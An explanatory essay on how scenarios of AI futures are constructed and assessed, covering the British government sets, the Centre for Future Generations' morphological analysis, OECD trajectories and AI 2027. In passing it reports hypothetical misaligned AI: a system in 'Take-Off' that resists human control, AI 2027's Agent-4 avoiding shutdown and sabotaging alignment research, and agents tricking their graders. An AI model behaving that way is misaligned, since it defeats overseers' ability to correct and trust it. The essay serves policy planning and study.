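# How scenarios of AI success and failure are built and judged

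## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could unfold, including the causes and their sequence. Governments, research institutes and companies write scenarios to prepare for events they cannot predict. Many recent ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same people often produce both.

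The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has published both a forecast and a scenario of how AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers. The forecast came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world instead. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

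The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came earlier and describes the same development as if it were history. In mid-2025, AI agents bungle office errands while specialised coding and research agents, out of public view, begin to transform their professions. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds the biggest data centres in the world, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. AI then takes over AI research, capabilities climb rapidly, and the story splits into two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows.

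A ministry can plan around the date in a forecast. If automated research will probably arrive in 2027, a regulator who needs three years to train inspectors has started too late. In 2028, anyone can check whether the forecasters were right. Forecasters can also revise the date as evidence comes in. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for a milestone in automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But a date gives little help in deciding what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

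A scenario gives the planner an order of events to work through. At each step, the planner can ask who would know what was happening, who could intervene and what they would need to have ready by then. But a long and specific story is very unlikely to come true as written.

### The basic terms

A date for AGI means little without a definition. By AGI, Sarma and colleagues mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition: a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most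 panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Wording alone can change such dates greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

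Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI, which may speed up progress because each better system can help build the next.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues contrast two ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A takeoff of several years can therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

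### From war planning to the oil market

The word "scenario" comes from theatre and cinema. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who wrote hypothetical accounts of how wars might start and escalate, adopted it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the term, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasized creating a story or myth more than forecasting. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), RAND, the US military and the French government took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into the corporate world in the 1970s.

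The central figure at Shell was Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they do well until something large changes, which is when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 percent.

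Wack's first scenarios were not much use. His team in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the country's oil regulations, into four futures, which led only to simplistic and conflicting strategies. The method began to work when the planners separated what past events had already settled from what was still open. Wack compared this to a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges, where anyone who knows that the rain has fallen also knows that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. In the oil market, the planners went through the exporting countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Producers would therefore have good reason to hold back oil while demand kept growing. By 1973, before that autumn's disruption, the team treated a steep price rise as certain and left open its date, its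 size and how governments and companies would react.

Wack had given up forecasting a single path, but his 1973 scenarios still contained an unqualified prediction. The Harvard Business Review is therefore only partly right that scenario planning in the Shell style "has never really been about predicting the future."

Shell also declined to attach probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain why in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*. Probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. If planners give four scenarios 25 percent each, the total is 100 percent, leaving nothing for a future none of them has imagined, which is a serious omission over a fifteen-year horizon.

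Derbyshire and colleagues also object that a probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. They borrow an example in which a woman considers bets on tennis matches. In one match, she knows both players well and expects it to be close. In another, she has never heard of either player. She may give each player a 50 percent chance in both matches, yet many people would accept the first bet and refuse the second. Other practitioners do use probabilities, and some methods, such as cross-impact analysis, require them. Shell's planners did not avoid likelihood entirely either, since Wack called one family of his 1972 scenarios the most likely outcome.

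### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes four ways of thinking about a future. A future is possible if nothing rules it out, plausible if it could happen given what people know now, probable if it is likely, and preferred if somebody wants it.

In one of Wack's 1972 scenarios, oil stayed plentiful, which was possible but implausible. The scenario required finding the necessary reserves in every oil province. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 percent chance of doing so in any one province, but only a very small chance in all of them. The producing countries would also have to drain their reserves to suit their customers and bank money that inflation would erode. Finally, because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand.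 Wack's team called this the "three-miracles" scenario and included it to show managers who still believed in steady expansion what that belief required.

A preferred future need not be probable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan for delaying superintelligence and states that this is not the project's best guess about what will happen. Plausible futures are harder to separate from probable ones, and scholars dispute whether anyone can judge plausibility without some view of probability. Spaniol and Rowland nevertheless find that schools of scenario writing have formed around these categories. Intuitive logics, which grew out of Shell's work, aims at plausible futures, while *la prospective* starts from preferred ones and a more statistical school starts from probable ones.

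### Three kinds of AI scenario

AI scenarios divide along similar lines. An exploratory set describes several contrasting futures without presenting any of them as the expected one. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set in June 2026, with five scenarios for 2030. Drawing on workshops with experts, the office varied six critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of workers and cooperation between countries. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, competitors neglect safety as they race, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any intervention by the British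 government, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is another set for policymakers, and includes a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

*AI 2027* is a single best-guess history. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending anything. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis has value even if the hypothesis is unlikely. *AI 2027* does not fit easily into Spaniol and Rowland's definition, assembled from more than 400 earlier ones, which requires scenarios to come in sets of meaningful alternatives, because its two endings share most of one story.

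Its title has also caused misunderstanding. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when the probability peaks early and then trails off over many years.

The third kind of scenario is the recommended future, and the fullest example is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it in July as a "new prescription" from the same group. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the AI Futures Project would otherwise have placed it. *AI 2040* presents the governments' adoption of the plan as a recommendation and the consequences as a prediction. Its authors wrote it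 partly as an exercise in scenario scrutiny, testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which it works. They believe that most AI policy proposals would fail this test.

Readers have to know which kind of scenario they are reading before they criticise it. If AI progress speeds up, *AI 2027* may become more credible as a prediction, but that wouldn't count against "Slow Burn", because nobody claimed that it would happen. Likewise, to refute Plan A, a critic would have to show that the deal would collapse or that its effects would differ from those in the story. Showing that governments ignored the plan would not be enough.

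### Why AGI invites scenarios

Forecasters prefer to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. AGI has no similar past cases, and Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, notes that nobody can count how often humanity has come through such a transition and how often it has failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, and call it impossible but worth attempting. Sarma and colleagues do, however, find predictive signal in trends in computing power, capital investment and the regular improvement of models with scale. These trends are more useful for predicting what AI systems will be able to do than what people will do with them.

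A narrative can also follow how people react to one another, which a trend line would hide. Wack's team had to consider such reactions when planning for oil. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Looking at it from the Saudi side, the planners concluded that the government could not in good conscience produce that much, because it would have no useful way to spend most of the revenue. AI companies and governments likewise watch their rivals. Sarma and colleagues observe that a firm may invest heavily in AI without believing that AGI is near, because letting a competitor get there first would be catastrophic. They also warn that the firms making the boldest predictions are often those that invest the most, so prediction and spending reinforce each other.

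Experts also disagree, though some of the disagreement is only apparent. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will appear and the second when it will affect the economy. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Debate does not reliably resolve these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute once had AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, debate existential risks for months with incentives to persuade each other, but they did not converge on the risk from AI.

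Sarma and colleagues trace much of the dispute to three questions: whether larger versions of existing systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly capabilities will improve after that, and how fast the economy will adopt them. A forecaster can give a date without stating answers to these questions, but a scenario writer has to choose an answer to each, at least for the story, so a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

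Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for AGI much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first settling how likely it is. This works well for measures that would help in nearly any future. But most strategies succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely, as Convergence Analysis acknowledges, and that requires forecasting.

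## How is a set of contrasting AI futures built?

People who build a set of scenarios choose several answers to each disputed question, where a single scenario needs only one, and must then work out which answers can occur together. Five yes-or-no questions already allow 32 different futures, which is more than a minister will read, so much of the work is deciding which to discard. Anyone judging a set needs to know how its builders made those decisions.

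A set of contrasting AI futures can be built in many ways. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) sorted 23 variations of scenario technique from the literature into eight categories. The two approaches that matter most for AI are Intuitive Logics, a workshop method, and morphological analysis, in which the builders list every combination of outcomes for the main uncertainties and remove the inconsistent ones.

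### Eight stages and four quadrants

*Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) divides the standard workshop into eight stages. The group first agrees on an issue and a time horizon (stage 1). *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the issue is the effect of further waves of coronavirus on the United Kingdom. Participants then write down driving forces, meaning anything that could push the issue one way or another, first alone and then together (stage 2). They sort the forces into clusters and draw arrows of cause and effect inside each one (stage 3). Each cluster leads to an outcome, such as the number of deaths from the virus, but the group has not yet said whether that number will rise or fall. In stage 4, the group gives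 each cluster two outcomes, the most extreme ones that still seem plausible.

In stage 5, the group ranks the clusters by how much they would affect the issue and how uncertain they are, and keeps only the top two, A and B. It defines the extreme outcomes of A (A1 and A2) and B (B1 and B2) in stage 6, then crosses them in a two-by-two matrix. In stage 7, the participants list the broad features of each quadrant. In stage 8, they split into smaller groups to write the stories, with the key events, their order and the reasons for them.

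The four scenarios are bound to differ, because no two quadrants share both outcomes. How much they differ depends on stage 4, where Derbyshire and colleagues found a weakness. In a simulated exercise, they asked people to put figures on the extremes of several clusters. Some were asked for "probable" extremes, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The probable and plausible figures did not differ significantly, but the surprising ones were more extreme. A group that looks for plausible extremes may therefore cover only the range it already expected.

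Wright and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In the standard workshop, people reason forward from familiar causes and issues in the news, so their scenarios are plausible but not very surprising. To correct this, the group can work backwards. It takes one of the organisation's objectives, imagines an extreme success or failure in meeting it, and asks what could have caused that outcome. The group then tries to make the outcome even more extreme, and if it can't, it has to write down why.

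### Why two axes are too few for AI

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* uses two factors, the advance of AI and the development of talent, to build four futures for 2030. Those may well be the right factors for a company planning its recruitment, but there is no axis for who controls the most capable systems, whether those systems do what their developers intend, or relations between the United States and China. A writer can still include such things in the story of a quadrant, but this settles them without comparing the alternatives, and two scenarios that should have been separate may end up as one.

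If each uncertainty has two possible values, the number of possible futures doubles with each uncertainty added, from four with two uncertainties to 32 with five and 512 with nine. Morphological analysis makes this manageable by checking pairs of values before whole futures. If two values contradict each other, the builders can discard every future that contains both, which is a quarter of the total. Nine two-valued uncertainties produce 144 pairs, which a small team can discuss in a few days. Going through all 512 futures would take much longer, and people would probably stop paying attention well before the end.

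### The British set: 32, 13, five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combined this technique with workshops. The office built the set hurriedly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, consulting more than 70 experts. It began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each, it defined two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight and the other was an early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. The office admits that allowing only two outcomes per uncertainty is unrealistic, but it did so to limit the number of possible scenarios and restored the detail when it wrote the stories.

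Two values for each of five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The office tested every outcome against every other and eliminated 19 combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. The experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose five that they found sufficiently diverse and interesting. The other eight had also passed the office's test, but the experts preferred these five. The office's account of the method gives the counts but not the rejected combinations, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of those eight deserved a place.

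The 2023 scenarios, like those of 2026, leave out any new British policy. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require new policy, so the office included no largely favourable scenario, although it did not consider such a future implausible. It conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible.

For the June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept the method but rewrote every scenario. It also made jobs and use separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them. The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means AI is in widespread use, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. A high score can also be bad news, since a 5 for displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

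| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the headings of the narratives; the office's charts and annex differ from them by a point in places.

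In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of a lack of computing power, specialised data and better model designs. AI writes nearly all code but remains weak at open-ended work. Firms adopt it about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have closed much of the gap with the models that companies keep to themselves. AI is cheap, and middle-sized countries depend less on the United States. Criminals and hostile states also benefit, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

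The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also share the same level of AI capability, with AI able to do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, allied countries have adopted common safety standards after dangerous incidents, though compliance is hard to verify. People still take part in most tasks, many new jobs appear and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, and employers use them mainly to replace staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, shoppers spend less, and much of the profit goes abroad, so Britain gains little growth from AI.

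Take-Off is the only scenario at the top of the capability scale, with AI surpassing the experts from 2029. Automated AI research has sped up progress. The most advanced system acquired goals during training that include resisting human control, and its operators are unaware of this. They are racing to stay ahead of China, and have dismissed the warnings and given the system significant control over critical systems. Economic growth is as fast as in the post-war boom, and unemployment is higher than in a recession.

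The table shows how diverse the set is. Adding up the differences between two rows gives a rough distance between the scenarios, up to a maximum of 24 points. Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart, at 17. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are closest, at 8, although AI has average human ability in one and superhuman ability in the other. Both have concentrated ownership, mass job losses and hostile international relations, and they differ most in security.

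Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have nearly the same scores for capability and adoption, so a two-by-two matrix of those factors would barely separate them. Yet they are at opposite ends of the scale for cooperation, and one has stable employment while the other has a jobs crisis. Scoring displacement separately from adoption allowed the office to tell the two scenarios apart.

The set has no scenario in which very capable AI is little used. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and every scenario that scores above 1 for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. It acknowledges, however, that law, culture or scarce access could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces. A more serious omission is a future in which AI surpasses experts and also does what it is told. The only future with top capability has the lowest possible score for security.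 The 2023 set had two futures with top capability, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4, but the update merged them. A department that wants to study what the missing future would mean for Britain will have to write its own scenario.

### Nine parameters and 512 futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that writes mainly for European policymakers, used morphological analysis on a larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change a major decision, such as where to invest or whether to sign a treaty. It cut them to nine by looking for causal independence, dropping parameters that were mainly causes of others ("upstream") or mainly consequences of them ("downstream").

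Each of the nine survivors is a statement that is either true (1) or false (0), usually with a threshold:

- AI agents can reliably carry out common multi-step office tasks.
- AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails on closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Somebody knows how to make AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work ("scalable alignment").
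- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched large projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

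Thresholds make the statements checkable, but some are arbitrary. For example, a lead of eleven months and a lead of thirteen months count as opposite states.

Nine such statements give 512 combinations. CFG then looked at pairs and triplets and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Unlike the British office, it published four exclusions. It removed futures in which research is not automated and alignment remains unsolved, because misalignment is a smaller worry when AI is less capable. It removed futures with an arms race but no automated research, because AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority without such research. It also removed futures that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead and no treaty, and one of the two ways in which powerful open-weight models can combine with guardrails.

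These four rules do less than one might expect. Automated research, alignment and the arms race have eight combinations among them. With automated research, all four settings of the other two remain; without it, only one does, which makes five. The front-runner, the American lead and the treaty also have eight combinations and lose one, leaving seven. Open-weight models and guardrails have four and lose one, leaving three. No rule touches office agents, which keep both values. The number of futures left is

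5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

CFG used judgement to cut the remaining 210 futures to ten. The team grouped similar combinations and discussed which groups policymakers most needed to see. If changing one parameter did not alter a story's lesson, the team folded that variation into another scenario. CFG writes both that it had no fixed number in mind and that it aimed for at most ten, to avoid overwhelming its readers. None of this is improper, but the systematic part of the method only cut 512 futures to 210, which is still too many for a reader to absorb. More of the useful narrowing therefore came from the team's judgement.

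### Checking the exclusions

Two of the exclusions appear to conflict with CFG's own definitions. In one, CFG describes a narrow American lead as at least a year, but its parameter list defines it as less than a year. Read as written, the rule would forbid a coherent future in which one American company is more than a year ahead of everyone, including China. The rule makes sense under the original definition, because if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, no American developer can be a year ahead of the whole field. A multilateral consortium could be, which explains why the rule applies only where there is no treaty. Strictly speaking, a Chinese developer could be too, but CFG excludes that possibility without discussing it.

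The other conflict concerns open-weight models. CFG explains that it left out futures where such models are powerful and nobody misuses them on a large scale because these were less useful for planning, though it did not think them unlikely. But the notation next to this explanation excludes open-weight models = 1 with guardrails = 0, where 0 means that the guardrails fail. Taken literally, this excludes the misuse that CFG wanted to keep, including one of its published endings, in which hackers use a freely available model to attack shops and local governments. The explanation must therefore be the correct version. Even so, it matches the guardrails parameter only loosely, because that parameter covers closed models, not open ones.

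Correcting either slip changes which futures remain, but the total is still 210 because the corrected rule removes as many futures as the original.

More oddly, if the rule on alignment removes every future with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, then progress can stall only in worlds where somebody has already solved alignment for systems beyond human judgement. That seems less likely than progress stalling with alignment unsolved. In the finished slow-progress scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. The team presumably meant that alignment makes little difference when progress stalls, and so treated solved and unsolved alignment as one case.

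This kind of checking is possible only because the rules are published. Published rules also let a reader reject one judgement and keep the rest. For example, a reader might think that the US and Chinese governments could each put more than $10 billion into a race before anyone has automated research, because they expect it to happen. That reader can delete the arms-race rule, which raises the total from 210 futures to 252, and examine the 42 that were added. A critic of the British set can say that a scenario is missing, but can't find out whether the office rejected it as incoherent or the experts voted for something else.

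### Five stories with two endings each

CFG revised the draft further after consulting 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. To avoid commercial interests, it excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. In the first version, an arms race led to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought the powers might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry, so the team wrote both endings.

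The finished set has five scenarios, each with two possible endings. Plateau, where AI runs into technical limits, ends in either "A Bright Winter" of useful and affordable tools or "Decentralised Mayhem". Big AI, where a few companies dominate, ends in either "The Agent Economy" or "Silicon Blackmail", in which even governments cannot challenge those companies. Diplomacy, where a major AI incident slows development, leads to "Licensed Utopia" or "Unstable Pause". Arms Race leads to "Hot War" or "Multipolar World". Take-off leads to "The Cognitive Revolution" or "Loss of Control", and CFG's estimates of how far AI has automated research are identical in both from 2029 onward. The set therefore varies what happens to people while holding capability constant at the top of the scale, which the British update does not do.

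CFG reduces all this to two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. These again form a two-by-two matrix, which here helps readers see how the scenarios relate. The matrix would have been a poor tool for building the set, because ten endings have to share four quadrants.

The parameters that CFG dropped still appear in its stories. CFG classed a shortage of training data as upstream, and that shortage stops progress in "Plateau". It also classed a Chinese move on Taiwan as upstream, and an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the world economy in "Hot War". Job losses, which CFG treated as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, get less attention. The British office gave them their own axis, and the contrast between its two middle scenarios depends on that axis. CFG also chose to say little about particular industries or daily life.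 A labour ministry would therefore get more from the British set, while a foreign ministry would probably get more from CFG's.

### The OECD's ladder

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four rates of progress instead of building a grid. They reviewed the research, interviewed experts and extended existing trends. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take a person hours, and in Progress Slows, it can do tasks that take hours or days. In Progress Continues, it can do many professional tasks that take a month. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work in general.

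The scenarios differ mainly in capability, which they describe in more detail than the other two teams' scenarios do. Each future is scored on nine indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and robotic intelligence. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at about the same rates relative to one another as they do now. Since they might not, each scenario has two variants. "AI as a Narrow Tool" is a variant of Progress Stalls in which only problem solving is better. "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" are variants of Progress Continues, and AGI and superintelligence are variants of Progress Accelerates.

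Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons for and against the plausibility of a scenario. In support of Progress Stalls, they point to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because going faster was impractical. Against it, they note that some improvement in algorithms is likely by 2030. They could not rule out any of the four scenarios on evidence up to October 2025.

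Part of the lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, soon became outdated. Its figures assume that AI levels off at twice its reach at the time, which for software meant tasks that take a human expert four hours, with success more than half the time. By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best systems had reached tasks of about 12 hours at a success rate of around 50 percent, according to measurements by the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. AI could still plateau, but only at a higher level.

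The OECD scenarios barely cover who owns AI, whether it is safe, or what happens to jobs and treaties. They include regulation, investment and public opinion as factors that might speed AI up or slow it down, but don't describe how those factors might themselves change. The four trajectories are most useful to planners as a detailed capability axis to combine with other uncertainties.

The British office, CFG and the OECD team all declined to say how likely their scenarios are. They agree that both a slowdown and a takeoff are plausible, but their sets of scenarios are not independent, so some of that agreement may come from asking the same people. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to CFG's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised on the British update. CFG also consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*.

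### Letting a machine fill the set

Morphological analysis produces end states. It can show that an arms race and a narrow American lead are compatible, but someone still has to invent the events that lead there. CFG chose its combinations first, then wrote its stories year by year. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) start from the events and use a program to find the end states. They argue that workshops cover only the factors participants have time for, reflect the participants' biases, and are too much trouble to repeat whenever conditions change.

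The analyst first describes the starting situation and lists possible events, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it causes. The analyst also picks the drivers, which are the factors that distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events in a story. A program then searches for every combination of outcomes it can reach within that limit and returns one story for each. It does not rank stories by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

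A simplified version of Shell's oil problem illustrates this. In one sequence, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In another, the producers' cartel splits and the economy grows. Under a further rule, an embargo can last only while the cartel is united. This rule works like an exclusion in morphological analysis, but it applies at every step of the story, not only at the end.

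Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on wars and shipping routes. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair can be at war or not, there are 32,768 possible combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events, the program found eight combinations. Together they included wars between five of the pairs, among them the three wars that broke out between those countries in the next five years. For the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

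That is a good result for so small a set, but a large reservation is that the authors already knew which wars had happened when they tested their rules. Their starting data came from 2021, and they published in 2026. Neither case concerns AI. To use the program for AI, an analyst would have to write down, for example, what makes a government nationalise an AI company or how an accident changes the chances of a treaty. The British office found that some of these links can run either way, since more capable AI might divide countries or frighten them into cooperating. An analyst who allowed only one of those effects would get a narrower set of futures, however thorough the search.

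## How is one detailed AI future written?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without choosing an end state first. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until the story reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

The work took more than a year. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play companies and governments, and on feedback from over 100 people. After publication, the team paid for criticism. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists rewards of $100 for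 an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

When writers work forwards in time, they have to make each period follow from the one before. If China steals a model in February, they have to work out what the White House does in March, whether or not it suits the plot. Someone who starts from an end state can always arrange events to reach it. But when writing forwards, an early mistake affects everything after it, which is a good reason to discard the first draft.

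The writers also had to decide what "best guess" means for a story with hundreds of details. Picking the most likely event at every step doesn't work. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something really wild happens. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three, but this method would never include one. He thought the team should probably have put in more wild events, though critics could have called each one far-fetched. Some details were unlikely whatever the team chose. For example, the story needed an AI system with particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they picked a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

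The team first finished the ending in which the race continues, then went back to the branch point and wrote a second, more hopeful one. Lifland said they wanted to see what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland said the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. Only the first ending came from asking what would happen next, so the two should not carry equal weight as predictions.

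### The story up to the branch point

In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 helps its researchers improve algorithms 50 percent faster. China, short of chips, begins to merge its companies' AI research into one national effort. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. Agent-3 follows in March and can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, with goals that amount to continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The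 government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The safety team wants the committee to stop all use of Agent-4, but China's best project is only two months behind. The committee keeps going in one ending and slows down in the other.

### How trends constrain the story

According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start." *AI 2027* mostly extends straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores through the end of 2026. After that, AI in the scenario begins to speed up its own development, the trends are no longer straight, and *AI 2027* says its uncertainty grows substantially.

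The computing figures show how such a line limits the plot. In late 2025 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it trains a model for 150 days (about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds) and gets 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, a rate the footnotes use elsewhere, the total is

2.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations.

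In the story, OpenBrain will be able to train a model with 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times what GPT-4 needed, although the text rounds this up to a thousand. For OpenBrain to train a much larger model in 2026, the story would have had to give it more chips, more electricity and the money for both.

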